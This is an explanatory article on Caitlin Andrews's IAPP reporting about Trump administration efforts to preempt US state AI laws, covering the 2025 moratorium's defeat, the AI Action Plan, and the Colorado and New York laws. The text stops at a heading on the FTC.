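# Caitlin Andrews's reporting on Trump administration AI policy and federal preemption of state AI laws

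## Andrews's work at the IAPP and how federal law can override state law

Caitlin Andrews is an American journalist who covered artificial intelligence as a staff writer for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership organization for people who work in privacy and AI governance. In 2025, much of her reporting concerned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. States had begun to pass their own AI laws while Congress had passed very few, and the Trump administration and its allies wanted the states to stop.

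Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (the moratorium) into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July 2025. On 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which relied on federal money and pressure from agencies. On 11 December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework (the December order). Supporters of all three measures complained of a "patchwork", their word for AI laws that differ from state to state. Many state legislators replied that they had acted because Congress had not.

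### From statehouses to AI policy

Andrews comes from New Hampshire, where she graduated from the state university in 2014 and worked at two newspapers, Foster's Daily Democrat and the Concord Monitor. She moved to Maine in 2019 to cover politics. She spent three years at the Bangor Daily News, reporting on politics, the State House and health care, and then had a first stint at The Maine Monitor, a nonprofit news service, where she covered state government in 2022 and 2023. Her staff biography on the IAPP's site, *Caitlin Andrews*, lists her beat there as artificial intelligence, with contributions to the daily and weekly newsletters.

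Andrews has since returned to Maine news as a housing reporter for The Maine Monitor (*Caitlin Andrews joins The Monitor as housing reporter*). By 2 April 2026 she was on WERU's *The Maine Monitor Radio Hour* (2026), discussing a fund for turning empty schools into housing.

### The IAPP's readers

The IAPP sells training and professional certificates, runs conferences and publishes news. Its newsletters include a daily digest and separate ones for the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, according to the IAPP's biography of Jennifer Bryant, a colleague of Andrews. It also keeps a tracker of state AI bills, which it pointed readers to in *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. Certificate holders can claim continuing-education credit for reading some of Andrews's articles. The organisation describes itself as "policy neutral" and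 labels its opinion columns, such as *A view from DC* (2026) by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, its managing director in Washington.

Many readers are lawyers, compliance staff or AI governance professionals, who make sure an organisation's use of AI complies with law and internal policy. Compliance takes months and costs money, so they need to know when state laws take effect and how likely Congress is to override them. For example, if a state law requires an employer to assess its software for screening job applicants by a fixed date, the employer has to start well before then. If Congress then voids the law, the work may be wasted. But if the employer skips the work because it expects Congress to void the law, and Congress doesn't, the employer will be in breach.

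In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, which recommended Andrews's article on the Action Plan as further reading, the IAPP argued that the plan could not succeed without trained AI governance professionals. That may be right, but the IAPP has a stake in the argument because it trains and certifies those professionals.

### The reports and their bylines

Andrews wrote five reports for the IAPP that bear on federal preemption. After the House of Representatives passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025, she wrote *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. She covered the Senate's 1 July vote in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* and the White House's 23 July plan in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. In August she wrote *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. The California Governor's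 Office announced on 29 September, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a law on safety disclosures by the largest AI developers. Andrews covered the signing in *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*.

Andrews's colleagues wrote other parts of the IAPP's coverage. Editorial director Jedidiah Bracy reported the moratorium's first success, a 29–24 committee vote in mid-May 2025, in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. A note at the end credits Andrews with contributing reporting but does not specify which parts, so the article is best treated as Bracy's. In *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, news editor Joe Duball examined which state powers were at risk. Zweifel-Keegan also analyzed the proposal.

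In most of these reports, Andrews first explains what the provision would do, then how it got this far and where it goes next, and finally what people think of it. The article on the Action Plan covers the plan's text on state funding, technical standards and security before turning to reactions. It starts with civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Reports, followed by trade associations. It ends with Peter Stockburger, a lawyer at Dentons, on what the plan would mean for organisations that already have governance programmes. The Colorado article instead gives a practising lawyer's view first. It also reflects Andrews's statehouse training, with details such as the term limit facing the law's sponsor, the session's probable length of three days and the approaching deadline for filing bills.

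The quotations vary in value as evidence. Much of the political comment comes from floor speeches, hearings and press statements open to any outlet, and Andrews credits Reuters, Axios and Politico for some facts. The lawyers' remarks are more useful because they explain what a provision would mean in practice, but each report quotes only one or two lawyers, far too few to show what the profession thinks of it.

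### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. The moratorium would have used express preemption, in which Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it overrides. Zweifel-Keegan quoted the draft in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*: "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years.

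How far a preemption clause reaches depends on its wording. Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, told an IAPP conference that the House text would have stopped the state from enforcing opt-out rights in its privacy law as well as its AI statute. Bracy reported that Pietragallo also suggested a workaround, in which a state might pursue the same conduct as an unfair and deceptive practice without mentioning "automated decision making" in the case.

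Implied preemption does not require such a clause. Courts find it where nobody can obey both the federal and the state rule, where the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve, or where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room. All three require federal law on the subject, and there was little on AI. Writing about a leaked draft of the December order in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI doubted that existing federal regulations would preempt many state AI laws. He argued that companies facing heavy costs could already have sued on that ground, and he knew of none that had done so against the best-known state laws.

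Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority that Congress has given them, expressly or by implication. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, can override some state rules on telecommunications and information services. Bullock interprets the precedents to mean that AI systems are neither.

Courts can also strike down a state law without relying on a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it, a doctrine called the Dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine appeals to opponents of state AI laws because they can use it without Congress passing a law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that certain state AI laws impose excessive burdens on interstate commerce. Supporters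 of this view rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court rejected an Arizona rule that would have forced growers to pack their cantaloupes inside the state. Under *Pike*, even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

Bullock thinks the argument is weak, for two reasons:

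- In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court, as Bullock reads it, generally confined the doctrine to laws that deliberately favour in-state businesses. Even the argument's supporters typically concede that the state AI laws they dislike do not do this.
- Under *Pike*, a judge would have to decide that a law such as New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of the most capable AI models, brings too little safety for its cost. Bullock regards that as a policy judgement for the legislature.

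*Ross* did not overrule *Pike*, so the question remains open. Bullock also accepts that some state AI laws could fail, such as one that burdened out-of-state developers while exempting local ones.

The federal government can also leave a state law standing but withhold money from the state for keeping it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), contrasted the House's direct ban with the Senate Commerce Committee's version, which would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. Such a condition is legally secure when Congress sets it in a statute and stays within constitutional limits on coercion. A condition that an agency creates on its own is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Bullock's example is the Department of Transportation, which required grant recipients to cooperate in immigration enforcement. In November 2025,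 a federal district court in Rhode Island held those conditions unlawful because the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

Even so, Bullock thought the funding provisions were the part of the draft order most likely to affect state legislation. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year in grants, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. A state that would win in court might still go without its money for years, and some legislatures will drop a bill to avoid that. Small rural states need broadband money much more than California or New York does, so the threat is strongest in conservative states, which are the least inclined to fight the administration anyway.

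An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it does not displace state law. It can tell the Justice Department to go to court, have agencies look for conditions to attach to grants, or ask a commission to consider a rule, but the state law remains in force while they do so. Law firms told their clients the same about the December order. ZwillGen (2025) advised that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, and Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), expected little practical effect in the short and medium term. Alston & Bird, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025), also advised clients to keep complying.

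### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, is the law most often at the centre of this dispute. It passed in 2024 but never took effect. Loeb & Loeb, in *Colorado Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025), called it the first comprehensive US law on artificial intelligence. It covered "high-risk" systems that help make consequential decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Act would also have required risk management programmes, impact assessments and notices to consumers.

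Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the Act when he signed it. According to Littler, an employment law firm, he wrote to the legislature about its "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments before the start date of 1 February 2026. An attempt to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session. David Stauss, a partner at Troutman Pepper Locke, told Andrews that developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for a model's use after its release. Stauss said critics had at first called the bill "incredibly business-friendly", but start-ups and venture capitalists turned against it almost as soon as it passed. By May 2025 Polis was supporting the federal moratorium, which would have suspended the Act.

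Polis called a special session for August 2025. In Andrews's account, consumer and labour groups warned that a delay would reward technology companies for changing their demands during negotiations. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted a delay, though its president, Loren Furman, admitted that members did not agree on what a better law would contain. The legislature agreed only on a new start date, and on 28 August Polis signed an amendment delaying the law until 30 June 2026, as Greenberg Traurig reported in *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025).

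*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court, and that on 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked its enforcement while the case went on. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, and Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that the 2024 Act would not take effect.

The new law drops the broad duty to prevent discrimination. Instead, a company must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence a consequential decision. If the decision is unfavourable, the company must explain the tool's role, and the person can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, get a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a consumer advocacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt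 and that individuals cannot sue. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, said of the first, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of this the federal government caused. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the rewrite in the context of months of legal and political pressure, under a heading that mentions federal opposition and the lawsuit. But Polis and the industry were already objecting in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the first failed amendment came months before the December order. Federal pressure probably hastened a change that many people in Colorado already wanted.

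The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's case might delay it. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 kept the January date. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Its representative Jordan Crenshaw complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" gave businesses no firm basis for planning. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan was still telling IAPP readers to prepare for 1 January. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, found that a federal proposal still singled out the old Act in July, two months after Colorado had repealed it.

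## The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and its defeat in the Senate

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending measures that Trump wanted passed quickly. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they could pass the package without Democratic votes, but they had to follow Senate rules on what a budget bill can contain.

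### What the House passed

The House passed the package on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Andrews reported for the IAPP that Republicans had changed the moratorium since the committee stage. The earlier draft covered any law "regulating" AI. The final text kept the ten-year term but applied to laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told Andrews that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help states keep enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium before the floor vote, but the Rules Committee rejected her proposal.

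The reference to interstate commerce probably narrowed the ban very little, because companies sell nearly all commercial AI products across state lines. The bill's definitions were also broad. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) quotes its definition of an "automated decision system", which included any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". On a plain reading, that includes an ordinary credit score.

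Steve Elkins, a Democrat who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told Joe Duball of the IAPP that the ban would probably override the law's provisions on profiling, even though they never mention artificial intelligence. Elkins said profiling methods range from simple regression to neural networks, and no judge or jury could determine which ones count as AI. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, disagreed and expected existing privacy laws to remain in force because so many states have them and most companies already comply.

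Supporters pointed to the moratorium's exceptions, which would have let states enforce laws that help companies deploy AI and laws that treat AI like any other system doing comparable work. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, advised states to write technology-neutral laws. Instead of banning AI-driven discrimination in lending, for example, a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI, so even this law might have been barred unless it also applied to decisions by human loan officers.

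### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian advises on what breaks the rule, and overriding a ruling takes 60 votes. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had argued that the provision's purpose was to spend $500 million on federal computer systems and that the moratorium was merely a condition of the spending.

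Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, looked for a stronger link to the budget. He found it in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion federal fund for internet connections. The provision then went through several versions:

- **The first Senate draft** mentioned BEAD but would still have bound every state, whether or not it took new money, according to the Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. It also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws.
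- **The version that the parliamentarian cleared on 21 June** made broadband money depend on compliance. By then the text called the moratorium a "temporary pause", as Axios (2025) reported.
- **The 25 June revision** added $500 million in new money. Cruz also specified that states could pass "tech-neutral" laws that affect AI, such as general consumer protection rules.
- **The 29 June compromise** with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cut the ban to five years and listed kinds of state law that it would spare.

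A state could turn down a share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but hardly any state could afford to lose its share of $42 billion. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the later version put only the new $500 million at risk, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, thought the wording probably still put the whole $42 billion at risk. Duball reported that the parliamentarian asked the committee to clarify which money was at risk.

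### Tennessee's voice law under the compromise

Blackburn had objected from the start. At a Senate hearing in May, she argued that Congress could not impose a moratorium until it had passed protections of its own. She cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against using AI to copy artists' voices that matters to Nashville's music industry. Cruz insisted in late June that the moratorium did not affect the law "in any way", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Wont Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025), but Blackburn evidently wanted that assurance in writing.

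The compromise gave her an exemption for "generally applicable" laws, such as those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the clause also required such laws to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" in order to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purpose.

A Nashville singer might sue a company for distributing an app built to generate songs in the singer's voice without permission. The singer's lawyers would first cite the list, which includes laws protecting a person's voice. The company's lawyers would reply that a law on the list must still pass the burden test. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought the company would probably be right. A comma separates the test from the last item on the list, "a body of common law", which suggests that the test applies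 to every item. Common law is also general by nature, so it would rarely need a test of its own.

The court would then have to decide how heavily the ELVIS Act burdens AI. The enacted text, Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Under one clause, anyone who knowingly publishes a person's voice, or a simulation of it, without authorisation is liable. That seems to cover human mimics as well as machines, so the singer could fairly call it neutral. Another clause makes it unlawful to distribute an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose is to produce an identifiable person's voice or likeness. In practice, the companies that make such tools are AI companies. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the Act would most likely lose its protection, and EPIC (2025) argued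 that many laws against AI-driven harms must burden AI disproportionately to work at all.

The singer could also argue that the burden is reasonable given the law's purpose, because nobody can protect voices from cloning without burdening cloning tools. The company would answer that the test was "undue *or* disproportionate", so even a justified burden could fail if it fell mainly on AI. The clause on publishing a voice looks safer than the clause on tools, but a competent lawyer could argue either side of both. It was also unclear whether a ban on enforcement by states would apply to a private lawsuit like the singer's.

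Some supporters thought the critics were scaremongering. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the list only clarified an existing exemption. It predicted that states would instead stretch "generally applicable" to pass AI laws under another name. That could well have happened, but it would also have led to lawsuits. In Andrews's report on the Senate vote, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that the burden test could bring a flood of litigation and produce a different kind of patchwork of state rules.

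Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, overstated the case against the ban when she claimed that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law did not unduly burden technology companies. The wording quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* does not specify who has to prove anything. Her robocall example was better. Arkansas has banned telemarketing with automatic diallers and recorded messages since 1981. Because such laws treat machines differently from human callers, a court might well have found them not "generally applicable".

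### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, Andrews reported. The burden test had drawn immediate criticism, according to Axios, and Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

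The Senate was less opposed to the idea than the margin suggests. Andrews counted four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the provision from early in the Senate debate. With the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they would have had the 51 votes needed to remove it. Once Blackburn returned to the opposition, Cruz was probably going to lose, and other Republicans had little reason to go on record supporting an unpopular provision. The Center for American Progress, although it opposed the moratorium, also rejected the idea that nearly every senator was against a ban on state AI laws. It blamed the defeat on poor drafting and the convoluted approach needed to satisfy the reconciliation rules.

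Better drafting might have kept Blackburn's support, but it would not have won over people who objected to shielding technology companies at all. By the time of the vote, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states had opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. AP described weeks of campaigning by conservatives who distrusted large technology companies. One of them, the activist Mike Davis, urged listeners of Steve Bannon's podcast to call their senators about an "AI amnesty". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, told AP that this hostility to "Big Tech" made the difference.

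Andrews noted that the moratorium could still return when the bill went back to the House. The House approved the Senate's version, without the moratorium, on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### The arguments over a single national rule

Supporters argued mainly that differing state laws would hurt small companies. Obernolte told a House hearing on 21 May that the moratorium would help these companies succeed and was not a favour to the largest firms, which can afford lawyers in every state. OpenAI's Ben Rossen said at an IAPP event that companies had learned to manage differing state privacy laws because the laws share many concepts, but that states might not agree in the same way on AI. He said differing rules for the most capable models would be especially damaging.

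The number of state AI laws is easy to exaggerate. The R Street Institute wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws", but Frazier and Thierer had used the same figure for bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, and legislatures reject most bills. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that states had enacted dozens of AI laws over several years. The supporters whom Andrews quoted would have been more persuasive if they had estimated how much these laws cost a small company.

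Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. But the European Union has its own AI Act, whereas the moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Frazier and Thierer had a better precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress stopped states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax instead. The Center for American Progress replied that the 1998 law dealt with one well-defined activity. That seems right, because a court can recognise a tax on internet access much more easily than a law that "regulates" AI.

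Both sides drew on the failure of federal privacy law. Obernolte blamed state legislatures, which he said felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had resisted a federal privacy bill the year before. He expected states to resist a federal AI law too if they built up their own, so he wanted to stop them early. The trade association TechNet also argued that a pause would help Congress work out a framework with the industry. Blackburn argued the opposite on the Senate floor, where she listed bills on online privacy and AI copies of people that Congress had failed to pass, and said that the states had acted instead. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who had worked on his state's AI law, told Duball that Congress had not passed anything so complicated and technical in a long time.

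Obernolte may be right about the states' motives, but his remedy depended on Congress acting once the states had stopped. A moratorium could easily have made that less likely, because companies already relieved of state laws would have had less reason to accept federal duties in exchange for that relief. The Center for American Progress argued that conflicts between laws often push Congress to act, as when contradictory court rulings in the 1990s led to Section 230, the federal law that limits online platforms' liability for what users post.

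Obernolte and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also disagreed about how much protection would remain. Obernolte said states could still use consumer protection laws that did not target AI. Kak replied by citing a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after interacting with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge had allowed a lawsuit against the company to go ahead. That partly supports Obernolte, since the lawsuit didn't need a special AI law. But it came after the boy's death, and Kak wanted prevention. New York legislators, for example, had proposed that chatbots give users a suicide hotline number when conversations turn to self-harm. A state would find it hard to write such a rule without mentioning chatbots.

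In a letter to Congress on 3 June, state legislators argued that states can respond faster and that a freeze would stop them from finding out which rules work. Frazier and Thierer replied that even a few states with separate reporting and audit rules could raise costs for developers across the country. One of their two examples was a New York bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York Senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June, three weeks after the US House voted to stop states from enforcing such laws. The bill applied to large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that developers would have to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, conduct annual reviews and disclose safety incidents. The state could seek up to $10 million for a first violation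 and $30 million for later ones.

Its sponsor in the state Assembly, Alex Bores, told Andrews that the bill required less than the companies had already promised voluntarily. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, objected that developers cannot foresee every harm and might not offer advanced models in New York. Andrews's summary of the harms is slightly misleading because it lists help with chemical or biological weapons separately from the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the bill required both harm on that scale and a link to such weapons or to autonomous conduct by the model.

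Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments copied much of California's law on frontier models. They removed the requirement for an annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026, when its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

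The outcome weakens Frazier and Thierer's example, since New York dropped the audits and moved its law closer to California's without Congress forcing it to. Cooley told clients they could handle both laws with one compliance programme. Some differences remain. New York generally requires a report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

### The White House's part in the moratorium

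Andrews and Duball described the administration's role differently. In the July article on the AI Action Plan, Andrews wrote that the Trump administration had "tried to restrict" the states through the moratorium. In November, Duball wrote in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that Trump had made no direct public statement about the moratorium at the time, and that only Cruz had cited the president's support. In Andrews's account of the Senate vote, Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

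Both descriptions can be true, because senior officials campaigned for the ban while Trump said nothing publicly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed it on social media. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, also spoke in favour of the idea, although a spokesperson told Bloomberg that his office had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill. Davis told AP that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. After the vote, the White House said that Trump fully supported the Senate's version of the package, which no longer contained the ban.

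Andrews's wording goes a little too far if readers take it to mean that the White House designed the moratorium. Thierer proposed the idea, and Republicans in Congress put it into the bill. Andrews had been more careful in May, calling the provision's survival in the House one of the stronger indicators of the White House's approach to AI. Trump's silence may also have affected the result. Republican senators could vote against the moratorium without defying him, and Duball suggested in November that his open support might persuade some of them next time.

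## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and its pressure on state regulation

Three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. Andrews reported that the plan included "another attempt" to stop states from passing their own AI rules.

The plan was much weaker than the moratorium. It did not bind even federal agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' client briefing *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump signed three executive orders alongside it that do bind agencies, but they deal with political bias in the government's AI, permits for data centres, and exports. Any pressure on the states therefore depended on agencies choosing to follow the plan's recommendations. Andrews picked out recommendations concerning the White House budget office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC)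 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

### Grants and a state's "regulatory climate"

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees federal spending for the president. Andrews reported that it was to work with agencies that have AI-related discretionary money so that they consider a state's regulation when making awards. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also recommends that agencies limit funding if a state's AI rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". Andrews quoted the plan's general statement against funding states with burdensome rules but left out this test, which connects a state's law to a particular grant.

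Federal agencies choose who receives discretionary grants. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of more than 40,000 federal grant notices, describes how agencies already influence recipients' use of AI through a programme's objectives, judging criteria and restrictions. An agency could also use such notices to take state law into account.

A National Science Foundation programme shows how this might work. The foundation wants a hub in every state to help people and businesses use AI, and describes the initiative as informed by the Action Plan. According to NJIT's *TechAccess*, each hub will get $1 million a year for three years, with a fourth year possible.

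Suppose a public university in Colorado applies to run the state's hub, and OMB has persuaded the foundation to make state AI law a judging criterion. Foundation staff might reason that Colorado's new law on automated decisions will slow small firms' adoption of AI by making them send notices and explain rejections. The university could reply that Colorado needs a hub more than most states do, because the hub would teach firms how to comply. But the foundation would not have to show that the law had done any harm, because the plan requires only that the law "may" hinder the award.

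If the foundation refused, Colorado would lose $3 million, or $4 million with the extra year. The university and local businesses would bear that loss, although the legislature passed the law. The sum is also too small to change many legislators' votes, so many agencies would have to withhold money for the threat to work. The foundation would also give up its own goal of a hub in every state.

The university might also win in court. The plan tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and gives them no new powers, so the foundation would need to find authority for the condition in its own statutes. The Transportation Department failed to find such authority for its immigration conditions.

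A state that wins a grant might still lose it. In 2026, OMB proposed a rule that would let agencies end discretionary grants that no longer serve agency priorities or the national interest, to the extent the law permits. Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* describes the rule as giving agencies broad discretion. The rule covers grants generally, but an agency hostile to a state's AI law could try to use it to end that state's grants.

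Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote in an IAPP analysis that it was unclear whether the funding recommendation applied to any existing programme, but that it could serve as a "warning shot". By late 2026, no agency appeared to have refused a grant under the plan because of a state's AI laws. The more serious threat was to broadband money, to which the December order attached its own condition. About $20 billion of it was still on hold in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

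States may also test whether the government will actually withhold funding. Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that in November 2026 the state accepted $1.4 billion in broadband funding while standing by its net neutrality laws, which the programme forbids. Those laws stop internet providers from favouring some traffic, so the dispute was not about AI. But a state that will not give up its net neutrality laws for $1.4 billion is unlikely to repeal an AI law for a $3 million hub.

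### "Burdensome" and "prudent" laws

The plan opposes sending AI money to states with "burdensome" regulations, but it also opposes interfering with states' rights to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It doesn't define either term or give examples of state laws of either kind. Mondaq's *The 2025 AI Action Plan* also noted the lack of a definition for "burdensome".

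This leaves each agency to decide for itself. The Labor Department might think a law on hiring software protects workers, while the National Science Foundation thinks the same law slows adoption. A legislator who wanted to keep the state's grants could not know which view would prevail, and might drop a bill that no agency would have objected to. The vagueness probably makes the threat more effective politically. It also weakens the threat in court, because states can argue they had no clear notice of the condition.

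Trump's own remarks left little room for prudent state laws. When he announced the plan, he told reporters that the country needed "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" regulating the industry, according to Latham & Watkins, though the plan did not contain such a standard.

### The FCC's question about state AI laws

The plan also recommends that the FCC evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. If the FCC preempted a state's law, the state would lose the law itself, not just a grant. Zweifel-Keegan found it highly unusual for a White House plan to include tasks for the FCC and FTC, because presidents have not historically controlled independent agencies directly.

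The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, took up the recommendation within two months. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025) reported that he cited Section 253 of the Act at a conference on 16 September 2025. That section bars state and local rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. If the FCC finds a violation, it must ask for public comment and then preempt the rule as far as necessary. A state can keep a rule that treats competitors alike and is necessary for purposes such as public safety or consumer rights.

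On 30 September the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to wired networks. In one paragraph of *Build America* (2025), the agency asked whether it should consider if state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wired telecommunications services. In a parallel notice on wireless networks, it asked the public to "provide legal theories" for preempting such laws, according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). This request suggests that the FCC doesn't have a strong legal theory of its own.

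Most state AI laws have little to do with telephone service. If a state requires employers to tell job applicants that software helped reject them, a telephone company would have to show that this requirement effectively stops it from providing service. A state limit on using AI to route calls would be a better target, but few of the disputed laws regulate anything similar.

The consumer group Public Knowledge concluded in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that the FCC cannot. It suggested that the White House chose the FCC because no other federal agency has both the power to preempt and even vaguely relevant jurisdiction. FedScoop reported that Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency's authority "very dubious" because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI framework for it to enforce. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans,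 also opposed preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

The FCC does not seem to have gone beyond asking. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* listed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws, which included the December order, a White House framework for legislation and an FTC proposal, but no FCC action.

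### The FTC's review of its own cases

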